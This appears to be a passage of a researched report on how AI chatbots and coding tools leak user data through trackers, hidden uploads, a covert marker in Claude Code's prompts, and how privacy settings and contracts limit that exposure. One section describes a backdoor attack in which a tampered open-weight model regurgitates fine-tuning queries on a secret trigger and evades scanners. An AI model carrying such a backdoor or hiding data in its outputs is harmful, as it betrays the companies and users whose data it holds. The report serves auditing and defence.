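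Gemini, Meta AI and Duck.ai contacted no third parties in Jazlan and colleagues' test, but this result means different things for different companies. Gemini sent page titles to Google Analytics, which isn't a third party because Google owns both. Duck.ai removes users' IP addresses before passing their questions to the companies that supply its models.

### Private chats

Seven of the 20 chatbots offered a private or temporary chat. In those chats, Jazlan and colleagues found no prompt, title, conversation address or account detail going to any third party. They counted 13 links between a chatbot and an outside domain, compared with 178 in ordinary chats.

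That comparison exaggerates the difference. The 178 links come from all 20 chatbots, while the 13 come from only seven. The researchers also started recording ordinary chats when the page began to load, but started recording private chats only after the user had switched to private mode. Trackers that act when the site first opens would appear only in the recordings of ordinary chats. The absence of any conversation content is a stronger result, because the prompt came after recording had begun in both cases.

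None of the three chatbots that sent whole exchanges to Clarity had a private mode. The notices that developers show when a user opens a private chat mostly concern storage, training and personalisation, so users have no promise that their lower exposure to trackers in these chats will continue.

### When a link opens the conversation

A conversation's address often contains little more than a long random identifier. What a tracker's operator can learn from it depends on who can open the page. If only the account's owner can, the operator learns that a certain browser visited a certain conversation, and can recognise later visits. If anyone with the link can open the page, the operator can read the conversation.

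Bekos and colleagues cite a smaller study of what ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity pass on. In spring 2026, only the owner could open a ChatGPT or Claude conversation unless the owner had shared it. On Perplexity, anyone with the link could open a conversation held without an account. Grok made guests' conversations public and left registered users' conversations open unless they restricted access. It also sent conversation addresses and titles to Google Analytics, so Google received links it could have opened.

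The researchers announced that the services leaked users' conversations to trackers, but they also say they have no evidence that any tracker read one. The announcement is therefore easy to misread. For Grok, the evidence shows that a tracking company had the access it needed to open conversations, which is a serious fault in the product whether or not anyone used that access. For ChatGPT and Claude, the address alone would not have opened an unshared conversation. Those services disclosed only that the user had visited and, for ChatGPT, the conversation's title.

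The team also warned that private mode made no difference, but Jazlan and colleagues saw no conversation addresses leave private chats. Recording a private session on the same chatbots, starting from the first page load, would help settle the disagreement.

Refusing optional cookies stopped Claude's connection to the Meta Pixel and Grok's connections to Meta and TikTok. It did not stop Grok's connection to Google Analytics or Claude's connection to Intercom, which received the address of each conversation a signed-in user opened.

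### Forwarding between servers

Ad blockers stop trackers by recognising the addresses they contact. When a script on the page tries to reach facebook.com, for example, the blocker cancels the request. Developers can avoid this by sending the report through their own server:

1. The browser reports an event, such as a new conversation, to the chatbot's own domain.
2. The chatbot's server may add details that it already has, such as the user's email address.
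3. The server sends the event to an advertising company, which provides an address for this purpose. Meta calls its version the Conversions API.

The blocker runs in the browser, so it can detect only the first request. That request goes to the same company as the conversation, and blocking the whole domain would break the chatbot. An auditor's proxy and phone monitors also cannot show where the server sends the data next.

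Jazlan and colleagues saw signs of the first step on ChatGPT. Its website sent data to a chatgpt.com address with fields belonging to Datadog and Statsig, two outside companies whose tools monitor and test software. They counted this as traffic to OpenAI because the browser sent it there. Any count of third parties based on browser traffic will be too low for the same reason.

The study of four chatbots found that Claude's website downloaded a configuration listing eleven destinations for forwarded events, including services run by Meta, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google. The events could include the user's email address and the conversation's URL. Anthropic's settings for the Meta Pixel excluded the conversation's title. The study also found that the third message in a Grok session caused the site to send the conversation's URL and title to a server set up to forward them to Meta and TikTok.

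These configurations are good evidence of intent, but they don't show that a particular user's data arrived anywhere. Only the developers and the recipients have records of that. For both chatbots, forwarding depended on the user accepting optional cookies. Refusing them was more useful against forwarding than an ad blocker, because the refusal took effect before the data reached the server.

### How the developers responded

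The developers of ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been collecting conversation details, and Bekos and colleagues confirmed this before submitting their paper. The researchers also notified the developers of the other chatbots. TheLawGPT's developers fixed the problem by changing its tracker's settings. The developers of Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace passed the report to the teams responsible, and those of Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged receiving it. The paper mentions no reply about the other products.

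TheLawGPT's quick fix supports the researchers' view that much of the leakage was inadvertent. The trackers worked as they do on every website, and the developers had installed them without allowing for page titles that describe a user's problems. Several developers promised in their privacy policies not to share data for targeted advertising, while advertising trackers on their sites collected conversation titles. Carelessness explains this better than deceit, though the effect on users is the same.

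The privacy policies would not have helped users much. All 20 that Jazlan and colleagues read disclose some collection for purposes such as analytics or advertising, but eight don't name the third parties that appeared in the traffic. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn name some recipients but leave out Clarity, which was receiving users' conversations. Claude's and OpenRouter's policies are better, listing many recipients and the kinds of data each one gets.

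### The tracker lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity faced a proposed class action over trackers before the Comet case. On March 31, 2026, a user later identified as David Noel sued Perplexity, Meta and Google under the name John Doe, alleging that trackers on Perplexity's website sent his conversations to Meta and Google. According to Tech Policy Press' *As companies monetize AI courts will weigh in*, Noel had asked the chatbot for legal and financial advice, and he alleged that the trackers passed on complete transcripts with email and internet addresses, even in "Incognito" mode, which he called a "sham".

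Claims Journal's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) reported that Perplexity's spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, said the company had not been served with a lawsuit matching the description. Meta pointed to its rule against advertisers sending it sensitive information. That rule makes the website's owner responsible, but it doesn't stop a tracker from collecting a title that nobody has checked.

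Noel withdrew the case on May 1. PPC Land's *Perplexity data lawsuit dropped but the privacy questions remain* (2026) explains that he didn't need the judge's permission because no defendant had yet answered the complaint. The dismissal was "without prejudice", so he can sue again, and the court never ruled on whether his allegations were true. Kayne McGladrey, a cybersecurity commentator quoted in the article, thought the withdrawal was tactical, since courts had recently rejected similar claims on the ground that the data was not "in transit" when the defendant obtained it. In late June, the law firm Labaton Keller Sucharow was still inviting Perplexity users to sign up for claims over the trackers, in *Did Perplexity AI share your private conversations with third parties?* (2026).

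Later tests don't settle what Perplexity was doing before the lawsuit. Perplexity had stopped using the Meta Pixel by April 3, three days after Noel sued. Bekos and colleagues tested its website in May and found no titles or prompts going to trackers. The study of four chatbots, which began before the change, found that Meta received the addresses of Perplexity conversations and a cookie that identifies the browser. That is less than the complete transcripts Noel alleged, but if someone used Perplexity without an account, anyone with the address could have opened the conversation.

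## What can a traffic capture miss?

Some gaps in a capture are obvious. An auditor who finds an encrypted archive like ZCode's knows that some data is unread, and nobody expects a proxy on a laptop to show what a chatbot's server forwards to advertisers. Gaps are more dangerous when the capture looks complete and the tool appears to send nothing it shouldn't.

### Watching the wrong process

cereblab's first conclusion about Grok Build was the opposite of the one that made the news. The client had prepared archives of several gigabytes on the disk, and cereblab used nettop, a macOS tool that counts network traffic, to check whether they were leaving the machine. The reading for the process cereblab was watching stayed below 1 MB. cereblab concluded that the uploads were failing and that the client was deleting the archives locally.

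The count was accurate, but it left out the separate process that Grok Build used for uploads. Some uploads also bypassed xAI's servers, so a count of traffic to xAI alone would have missed them too. The client sent these straight to Google's storage using a presigned address, a temporary web address that already includes permission to upload. cereblab retracted its conclusion after capturing the requests with a proxy.

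The later tests also showed that the route depended on the size of the project:

| Project size | How the client uploaded it |
|---|---|
| 64 MB | One request to xAI |
| About 600 MB | Dozens of 7.5 MB chunks to xAI |
| About 3 GB | 50 MB parts sent straight to Google |
| About 12 GB | 75 MB chunks to xAI |

An auditor who watched only xAI's servers and happened to choose a 3 GB project would have found almost nothing.

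Comparing the reading with the router's count of all data leaving the laptop would have exposed the mistake. This check works only for large flows on a quiet machine, but those are the flows that cereblab nearly missed.

A capture can also end too early. According to TechDevNotes, an unofficial tracker of Grok Build releases, one change lets the program finish pending uploads as it exits, and one-off runs started from a script still send their uploads at that point. An auditor who stops recording when the answer appears would miss these uploads.

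Testing on a tidy project can understate how much a tool would take from a real user. The log in which wetlink found 339 queued uploads included a session started in the user's home folder, which normally holds all of a person's files. Willison (2026) quotes another user who reported seeing Grok Build upload SSH keys (used to log in to other machines), a password manager's database, documents and photos. Neither report is as well documented as cereblab's tests, but an auditor can easily check for this behavior by starting the tool in the folder above the project.

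### A message in the punctuation

An auditor can capture a hidden flow in full and still not notice it, if the information travels inside a request the tool is supposed to send. Anthropic's Claude Code had code that did this from April until the start of July 2026. In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, the pseudonymous software engineer Thereallo (2026) showed that the client could alter the line of the context that gives the model today's date. Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.

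The marker worked as follows:

1. The client checked ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, an environment variable that makes Claude Code send its requests to another server, such as a company gateway or a reseller. If the variable was unset or pointed to Anthropic's own server, the client wrote the date line normally and did nothing more.
2. Otherwise, the client compared the server's name with two lists built into the program. Schmalbach (2026), in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, counted 147 domains on the first, including those of large Chinese companies such as Baidu and Alibaba and of services that appear to resell access to Claude. One entry was just "cn", so every address ending in .cn matched. The second list had 11 keywords, such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", that point to Chinese AI developers.
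3. The client chose the apostrophe in "Today's" according to the result.
4. If the computer's time zone was Shanghai or Urumqi, the client wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens.

| Server name matched | Apostrophe in "Today's" | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Neither list | Ordinary apostrophe | 1 byte |
| Domain list | Right single quotation mark | 3 bytes |
| Keyword list | Modifier letter apostrophe | 2 bytes |
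| Both lists | Modifier letter prime | 2 bytes |

Four apostrophes and two date styles make eight combinations, so the line could carry three bits of information while growing by at most two bytes. The usual tests would all have missed the marker. A canary planted in the user's files wouldn't have turned up, because the marker copied nothing from them. Byte counts and lists of destinations would have looked normal. Turning telemetry off would presumably have made no difference, since the code that Thereallo published doesn't check any telemetry setting.

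Whether the marker appeared also depended on how the auditor captured the traffic. A transparent proxy, or the ordinary proxy setting that cereblab used for Grok Build, leaves ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL unset, so the marker never appears. Pointing Claude Code at a gateway triggers the check, but an auditor in Europe using an ordinary server name would still have captured a normal date line. Almost every capture without the marker would have accurately recorded what that machine sent but given a wrong picture of what the program does.

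Thereallo found the marker by reading the code of version 2.1.196. Searching the program for readable text would not have been enough, because Anthropic had lightly scrambled both lists. Schmalbach then compared releases and found that version 2.1.90 inserted a plain date, while 2.1.91 passed it through the new function. Anyone comparing the code of those two releases in April could have caught the change, but they would have had to read compressed code in which function names change from one release to the next.

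Comparing only what the two versions sent would probably not have revealed the change. Zechner (2025) had shown a convenient way to capture this traffic by inserting a little code into Claude Code that copied each request and reply to a file. The capture included the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), which the conversation files that Claude Code keeps on disk leave out. But on a machine with the usual settings, his method would have recorded the same date line before and after the change.

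Schmalbach captured no live traffic, and notes that Anthropic would receive the marker only if the server in between forwarded the prompt. A reseller that forwarded prompts unchanged would have delivered it. Thereallo's listing shows that the same part of the context could also include the user's email address in plain English. For someone using an unofficial reseller, the email address may well be more sensitive than the marker, and any capture would have shown it.

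### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Claude Code, confirmed the marker on X. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that he described it as an experiment from March, meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on Claude's answers. He said Anthropic had since put stronger protections in place and had been meaning to remove the code for a while. Anthropic had already raised its concern about such abuse in February, when it accused three Chinese developers of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Agentpedia's *The Claude Code Hidden-Signal Story, Explained*.

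The code first reached users in version 2.1.91 on April 2, and the release notes didn't mention it, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*. Anthropic removed it in version 2.1.197, released on July 1, and Agentpedia notes that the public list of changes for that release doesn't mention the removal either. 屠 (2026), in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*, observed that Anthropic neither disputed the technical findings nor explained why it had kept the mechanism quiet. Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude Code for work, citing "back-door risks".

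The obvious reason for the secrecy is that resellers can easily avoid a check they know about. Thereallo points out that changing the server's name or the time zone defeats it, so it would mostly catch ordinary software engineers with unusual setups. Schmalbach accepts that Anthropic has good reasons to look for unofficial resellers but argues that it could have disclosed that prompts may include information about routing. That seems right, because Anthropic could have done this without publishing the list of domains.

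People also disagreed about whether the marker was just telemetry. The most popular comment in a Reddit discussion, with over 1,300 upvotes, pointed out that ordinary software collects far more. Schmalbach replied, in effect, that normal telemetry has a name, a defined format and a policy that covers it, and the marker had none of these. The security company Malwarebytes similarly distinguished between a hidden channel and the telemetry that software engineers might expect. Like telemetry, the marker reported how someone had set up the program. But Anthropic didn't disclose it and put it where no telemetry setting would affect it, so it was a hidden flow, though a tiny one. "Backdoor" is the wrong word, since the marker gave nobody access to the user's machine.

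### The same program on another day

xAI turned off Grok Build's uploads from its own server on July 13, 2026, which shows how quickly a test result can go out of date. cereblab ran the test six more times and saw no storage requests. The program was still version 0.2.93, but xAI's server was now sending it different settings, including one that disabled codebase uploads. Another software engineer, Peter Dedene, reported the same setting on his account, according to The Hacker News. An auditor who began work the next day would have had a program with the same hash as cereblab's and a clean capture.

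Repeated testing let cereblab attribute the change to xAI and not to an update, because the settings from the server had changed and the program hadn't. The tests couldn't show that the change was permanent or that it covered every account. A separate analysis found that version 0.2.99 still contained the upload code.

Six clean runs would be weak evidence without the server's settings. If a client uploaded a project at random in one run out of five, the chance of seeing no upload in six runs would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Ruling out an upload rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence takes about 60 clean runs, since 0.95⁶⁰ is about 0.046. This assumes that the runs are independent and that nothing changes between them. More runs on the same afternoon wouldn't reveal uploads that the developer turns on the following week.

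Remote settings can also change in the middle of a test. Antunovic reports in *Claude Code Has a Remote Instruction Channel* that Claude Code requests settings from Anthropic before doing anything in the terminal, and refreshes some of them about every 60 seconds. The article first appeared on a software product's blog, and he says this isn't a vulnerability in the traditional sense. The server's reply also goes into the system prompt, so Anthropic can change what the client sends with each request without releasing a new version. Developers have ordinary reasons to want this, such as turning off a faulty feature quickly.

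What a tool sends can depend on who is using it and where. For example, cereblab used a consumer account, so it could not test xAI's claim about customers with zero data retention. The Claude Code marker depended on a time zone and a server name. An organisation should therefore test with the kind of account, network and location that its staff will use. A result from a personal account in another country is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't show what the tool sends when a company's staff use it.

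When a developer controls whether a feature is on, auditors can run a short canary test every day and after every update, which limits how long a change can go unnoticed. They can also turn on a dormant feature themselves and check whether the local protections hold. wetlink did this with Grok Build, using environment variables to force uploads on. A local setting that disables codebase uploads still blocked them, and the log recorded each skipped upload. This is much better evidence than a capture taken while xAI had uploads switched off, because it shows what would happen if xAI switched them back on.

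Blocking the upload at the network is harder. In most of cereblab's tests, Grok Build sent its uploads to the same server name as its model requests, so filtering by domain would fail, as it does for Cursor's telemetry. The organisation would need a proxy that decrypts the traffic and blocks only requests to the storage path.

### When the model itself carries the data

Running a model on one's own hardware removes most of these problems, but one must still trust whoever made the model. Many companies download an open-weight model (one whose maker has published the numbers it learned in training) and fine-tune it by training it further on their own examples. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* that a dishonest maker could later recover many of those examples.

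The maker would have to tamper with the model before publishing it, training it to repeat queries from its training data when given a secret instruction. This behavior persists when a company fine-tunes the model, and extends to the company's own data. The maker then only needs a way to send messages to the fine-tuned model, such as through the company's public website. A capture during fine-tuning would show nothing, because the data leaves the machine only later, in replies to someone who looks like any other visitor.

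The researchers tested four Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers), using two sets of 5,000 examples as the customers' private data. In the worst case under practical conditions, the tampered model gave back 76.3% of the queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when they assumed the maker knew something about the data in advance. Larger models leaked more than smaller ones. With one 7-billion-parameter model, the tampered version gave back 39.6% of the queries and an untampered one 9.1%, so most of the leakage came from the tampering. The tampered models did about as well as normal ones on general tests of ability, so a customer would have no reason to suspect them.

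The defences that the researchers considered all had serious drawbacks:

- Customers can ask the model for its training queries and see whether it is suspiciously good at repeating them. This gave some warning when the secret instruction was an ordinary sentence. When the researchers used one that nobody would guess, the tampered model gave back 6.2% of the queries, hardly more than the 4.6% from a clean one.
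- Fine-tuning for longer, in the hope of erasing the habit, could make the leak worse.
- Differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single example leaves much trace, did reduce the leak. It often makes the resulting model much less useful.

The attack depends on a common default in fine-tuning software, which trains the model to predict the queries as well as the answers. Training only on the answers should remove much of what the attack needs, so it's a sensible precaution for any company with confidential queries. Companies could also plant canaries in their fine-tuning data and block any reply that contains one. That would catch a maker who extracted thousands of examples, but probably not one who took only a few.

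*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) argues that methods like Zhang and colleagues' work poorly for rare, random strings such as passwords and phone numbers. It also warns that companies often run custom code that comes with a model, which gives a dishonest maker another way to get their data. A careful company can read that code before running it, but it can't read a model's weights in the same way. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier attack in which tampered weights make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. This reveals less than the record itself, but it could matter if the data came from a clinic's patients, for example.

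Scanning a downloaded model for tampering isn't reliable yet. In one evaluation, the scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) labelled four tampered cases as backdoored and a fifth as suspicious. It also labelled 17 clean cases as suspicious and passed none as clean, so a customer couldn't use it to decide which models are safe. The scanner's strongest verdict applies only to models altered to take a particular action, and repeating training data may not count as one.

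Zhang and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from experiments on models they had tampered with themselves. There is no publicly documented case of a model maker recovering customers' data this way, but this is only mildly reassuring, because a successful extraction would look like ordinary use of a public chatbot. The risk is much smaller for a fine-tuned model that only a company's own staff can reach, since the model maker would have no way to send it the secret instruction.

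## What do privacy settings and contracts promise?

Once data reaches a developer's servers, users have to rely on the developer's promises, made through settings and contracts. Each setting or contract covers only part of what can happen to the data. In the table, "open" means the control does nothing to prevent that stage.

| Control | Transmission | Retention | Access | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
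| Consumer "do not train" setting | Open | Open, though sometimes shorter | Open | Closed for future training |
| Private or temporary chat | Open | Usually shorter | Open | Usually closed |
| Telemetry switch | Stops usage reports only | Open for prompts | Open for prompts | Open for prompts |
| Business terms | Open | Limited | Limited to stated purposes | Closed unless the customer opts in |
| Data processing agreement (DPA), for personal data | Open | Limited after the contract ends | Limited to the customer's instructions | Limited to the customer's instructions |
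| Business associate agreement (BAA), for US health data | Open | Open | Limited | Depends on the business terms |
| Zero data retention (ZDR) | Open | Closed, with exceptions | Automated checks, with exceptions | Closed |

None of these controls stops a client from sending prompts and files, so the settings in Grok Build and ZCode could work as designed while the uploads continued. Users of the JetBrains AI Assistant can at least turn on a log of the requests it sends and read it in the editor. A traffic capture is a better test because the log is the developer's own record, but reading the log doesn't require a proxy.

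### Consumer settings

A training setting usually takes effect only from the day the user changes it. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, turning the setting off keeps both old and new chats out of future training, but doesn't remove them from models already trained or training runs in progress. Deleting a chat removes it from the user's history immediately and from Anthropic's storage within 30 days. However, if Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its rules, the company may keep the text for two years and the classifier's scores for seven, regardless of the training setting.

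Feedback buttons can also override part of a user's privacy choices. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on one of Claude's answers lets Anthropic store the whole conversation for up to five years. In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, the legal scholar Christakis compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. In at least two of them, one click on a feedback button overrode the user's training opt-out for the entire conversation, without a warning. Turning off Gemini's "Keep Activity" setting generally stops the service from saving chats, so users who don't want to contribute to product improvement also lose the ability to pick up an old conversation.

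Private chats mainly keep a conversation out of the user's own history. Anthropic doesn't train on Claude's incognito chats, even if the user has allowed training on ordinary ones. But the text still goes to Anthropic's servers, and the company's systems can flag it. Christakis points out that temporary chats don't restrict what a developer's staff and internal systems can do with a conversation.

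All five developers reserve the right to have people read consumer chats, for purposes such as safety, quality and support. Only Gemini prominently warns users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Reviewed chats can stay in storage for up to three years after the user deletes them. Christakis studied policies and interfaces, so his findings show what developers allow themselves to do, not how often their staff read conversations.

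Developers can also use chats for purposes other than training. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT for some users in the United States. It turned ad personalisation on by default and, for users with the memory feature on, chose ads based partly on past chats. All five developers promise in some form not to sell user data, but that promise doesn't prevent a developer from using the data for its own advertising or giving it to companies it hires to store, analyse or review chats.

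Christakis calls these protections "promise-based" and proposes a separate "Sealed Mode" for health and similar topics, with no model training, no advertising, short retention and very limited human access. He also wants independent checks, because otherwise Sealed Mode would also rest on a promise.

### How consumer data moved towards training

Anthropic was the last of the five to start training on consumer chats by default, according to Christakis. Until August 2025, it used these chats only if users had turned the setting on, according to Wheeler's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025), written for a project that tracks changes in companies' terms. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presented the new arrangement as a choice that new users would make at signup and existing users would make in a pop-up window. Anthropic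 first set the change for September 28, then moved it to October 8, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. After that, users had to choose before they could continue using Claude.

Anthropic describes a required choice, while Wheeler and Christakis describe a default. Requiring everyone to answer a clear question produces reasonable evidence of consent, but the evidence is much weaker if the answer is already filled in and people click through to get back to work. Either way, the change covered only new and resumed chats, so reopening an old conversation brought it under the new terms. The change did not affect customers on Anthropic's commercial terms.

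GitHub's change to Copilot was a clearer case of consent by default. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on March 25 that the company would train on data from Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users from April 24 unless they opted out. Users who had already turned off data collection for product improvement stayed opted out of training.

The data includes code that users send to Copilot, suggestions they accept, the code around the cursor, file names and the structure of the repository. GitHub may share it with related companies, including its owner Microsoft, but not with outside model providers. GitHub says training on data from Microsoft employees has already improved Copilot, with users accepting more of its suggestions in several programming languages.

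GitHub also promises not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", and it explains that it chose those words deliberately. The promise covers files that sit untouched on GitHub's servers, but if the owner opens a file with Copilot running, the parts that Copilot processes can become training data. Someone who works on a private project every day for months could contribute much of it this way.

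GitHub promises not to train on data from Copilot Business, Copilot Enterprise or repositories that an enterprise owns, but employees with personal plans may still work on their employer's code in other repositories. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* sensibly bars the use of personal plans on university code unless the user has turned training off and obtained written approval in advance.

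### What business terms permit

Anthropic agrees in its standard contract for businesses, the *Commercial Terms of Service*, that it "may not train models on Customer Content from Services." But under its *Service Specific Terms*, customers who turn on a setting called Development Partner Mode let Anthropic train on their data. An organisation that relies on the contract should therefore also check this setting and who has permission to change it.

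The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, its contract for business customers, allowed the company to use customers' content to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. OpenAI could not use the content to improve its products unless the customer explicitly agreed. Of the permitted uses, preventing abuse is the most likely to lead to a person reading a customer's text, and that person may work for another company.

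Developers call the outside companies that handle customers' data "subprocessors". OpenAI (2026) listed 19 in July, including cloud hosts such as Microsoft and Amazon. Two of them, TaskUs and Accenture, also moderate content for the API and ChatGPT Business. Both use staff in the Philippines for this work, and Accenture also uses staff in the United States and Canada. OpenAI may send them samples of text that its models have flagged, and it says the moderation platform keeps the samples only for the period of review.

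Customers can object to a new subprocessor, but they can refuse it only if they are willing to leave. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives them 15 days from the notice to object and treats silence as consent. If a customer objects, the two companies agree to look for a solution in good faith. OpenAI (2025) allows 30 days in the addendum that took effect in January 2026. If OpenAI and the customer can't agree, either may end the contract, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. Customers who don't subscribe to OpenAI's emails about its subprocessor list may have to learn of changes from a blog post.

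These two addenda are the companies' DPAs. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer may use it only on the customer's documented instructions. A DPA puts this duty into the contract. Many of its protections apply only to personal data, which limits their value to a software company because source code usually contains very little of it. For example, Anthropic promises to report a security breach within 48 hours, but defines a breach as one affecting personal data. The confidentiality clause in Anthropic's commercial terms protects code, but it sets no deadline for reporting a leak.

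The standard forms also fit some sensitive data badly. The GDPR gives extra protection to "special categories" of data, such as information about health or religion. Anthropic's addendum lists the special categories it expects to handle as "None". OpenAI's describes sensitive data as something a user might include "unexpectedly". A European clinic that plans to send patient notes every day fits neither description and should settle this with the developer before it starts.

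Long retention can apply to business customers too. Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days, but Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same periods for flagged material as the consumer policy, two years for text and seven for scores. When a contract ends, Anthropic promises to delete the customer's data within 30 days, unless it needs the data to comply with the law, resolve a dispute with the customer, or combat harmful use. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had a similar deadline and let the company keep content it considered abusive.

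### Zero retention and health data

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) defines zero data retention (ZDR) as a promise not to keep prompts or responses after the company has processed a request. Customers need OpenAI's approval for ZDR, and approved customers can still store data unintentionally because ZDR covers only some API functions.

Suppose a law firm with zero data retention (ZDR) wants a model to search a set of contracts. OpenAI doesn't retain text that the firm pastes into ordinary requests, but if the firm uses OpenAI's file storage and search index, OpenAI keeps the contracts until the firm deletes them, because the search needs stored files. Anything the model sends to an outside service falls under that service's retention rules. An administrator can also turn off ZDR for a single project.

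Even on functions eligible for zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps an image for manual review if its scanner detects possible child sexual abuse material. Anthropic also requires approval for ZDR, makes exceptions for legal duties and misuse, and keeps the results of its safety classifiers. It grants ZDR to one organisation at a time, so a company with several accounts may have it on only some of them. Anthropic says customers can check this in their settings.

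Both developers reserve the right to exclude particular models from ZDR. Anthropic excluded its most capable models in June 2026, then began to reverse the decision after customers objected (Willing, 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

A business associate agreement (BAA) is a contract that HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires when an outside company handles patient information for a hospital, doctor or insurer. A BAA doesn't require the developer to delete that information quickly. OpenAI, for instance, lets customers with a BAA process patient data using some functions that retain it.

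A BAA also doesn't necessarily cover every feature. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, the company offers the agreement for ChatGPT for Healthcare and to healthcare customers of its API. The agreement doesn't cover patient notes that a doctor pastes into another ChatGPT plan. It also doesn't cover live web search through the API, so a hospital's own application could fall outside it if a software engineer turned that feature on. On Claude's Enterprise plan, the organisation's main administrator has to turn on the HIPAA settings and accept the agreement. Anthropic requires a further step to cover Claude Code running on staff computers.

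### What an audit right is worth

Article 28 also requires suppliers to allow audits by their customers, including inspections. Under the standard contracts, suppliers meet this duty mainly by providing documents. Anthropic offers reports from annual outside audits, such as a SOC 2 report, which assesses security controls against an established standard. Customers can also ask for a summary of its latest penetration test, in which hired specialists try to break into its systems.

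A customer that wants to audit Anthropic itself must first agree on the start date, scope and duration with the company. The customer pays for the audit and normally covers Anthropic's costs too, but Anthropic covers its own costs if data protection law requires the audit or the audit follows a breach. A customer can usually audit Anthropic only once in 12 months, unless there are signs that the company has broken the agreement or a regulator requires another audit.

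OpenAI's version is narrower. It allows one audit or inspection a year, at the customer's expense, and only if the customer needs it to confirm that OpenAI is following the DPA. Where the law permits, OpenAI may instead provide a summary of its existing audit reports. The results are OpenAI's confidential information, so a customer couldn't freely publish its findings the way cereblab did.

Developers have good reasons for these limits. A company with many business customers can't let each one inspect its systems, and an inspection for one customer could expose another's data. Shared reports are sensible, and a large bank or government may negotiate more access. But a small firm that pays a few hundred dollars a month will hardly ever find an inspection worth the cost, so in practice its audit right amounts to a request for documents.

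An auditor can test whether a developer restricts staff access and has a working deletion process. These documents give some assurance that the company is well run, but they don't establish what happened to one customer's prompt, which is what a worried user would want to know. A review of server security also may not cover what the client collects on the user's machine, which is where the problems with Grok Build and ZCode began.

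Customers can test the client themselves, but they should read the contract first. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid attempts to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services", and its definition of services includes related tools. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also prohibited reverse engineering. Recording the traffic from one's own computer seems much easier to defend than unpacking a program's compressed code, which is how Thereallo found the hidden marker in Claude Code. A company that plans to unpack code should ask for written permission. Developers that want customers' trust should add a clear exception for privacy testing to their terms.

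### What can override a promise

A court can order a developer to keep stored data past its scheduled deletion. Anthropic may disclose a customer's confidential information when a law or court order requires it, but it promises to notify the customer where it legally can and to help narrow the request. OpenAI's deletion promises have an exception for data that the law requires it to keep. This exception applied on a large scale in 2025, when a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Such an order doesn't by itself permit training on the chats or let outsiders read them, but the chats will still exist if someone later asks a court for access.

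Control of the data can also pass to a new owner. Anthropic can transfer its customer contracts as part of a sale of substantially all its business, though customers need its consent to transfer theirs. The buyer would have to honour the terms, but customers who chose Anthropic because they trusted it would be dealing with a different company. Consumers face the same risk with less bargaining power. In December 2026, a buyer won the auction for the bankrupt chatbot service Character.AI, subject to court approval, and the company said that user data would move with the platform, except for that of users under 18.

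Whether a developer keeps its privacy promises also depends on its suppliers. In 2025, a breach at Mixpanel, which OpenAI used for analytics, exposed names and email addresses from OpenAI's API accounts, but no chats. Anthropic and OpenAI both accept responsibility for their subprocessors' mistakes as if they were their own. This is useful, but it only gives customers compensation afterwards, and the contracts limit the amount.

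Under Anthropic's terms, a customer can generally recover no more than it paid in the previous 12 months, and nothing for lost profits or lost business. A small company that pays $250 a month could recover at most $3,000 if Anthropic leaked the design of its main product. For beta features, the limit is $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is lower. OpenAI's 2025 agreement also capped liability at a year's payments, except in cases such as gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and accepted no liability for beta features. These limits are common in software contracts, and a supplier that charges $250 a month can't reasonably insure every customer's trade secrets, but they mean a customer may not recover its losses from a serious leak.

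The developer can also change the terms. Anthropic's commercial terms let it do so with 30 days' notice, and Anthropic says it emails customers about changes. Changes don't apply retroactively, and customers who dislike them can leave. The DPA is more stable, because Anthropic may amend it only when changes in data protection law require it. An important promise is therefore safer in the DPA than on a help page, which the developer can edit at any time.

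### When a broken promise becomes a legal case

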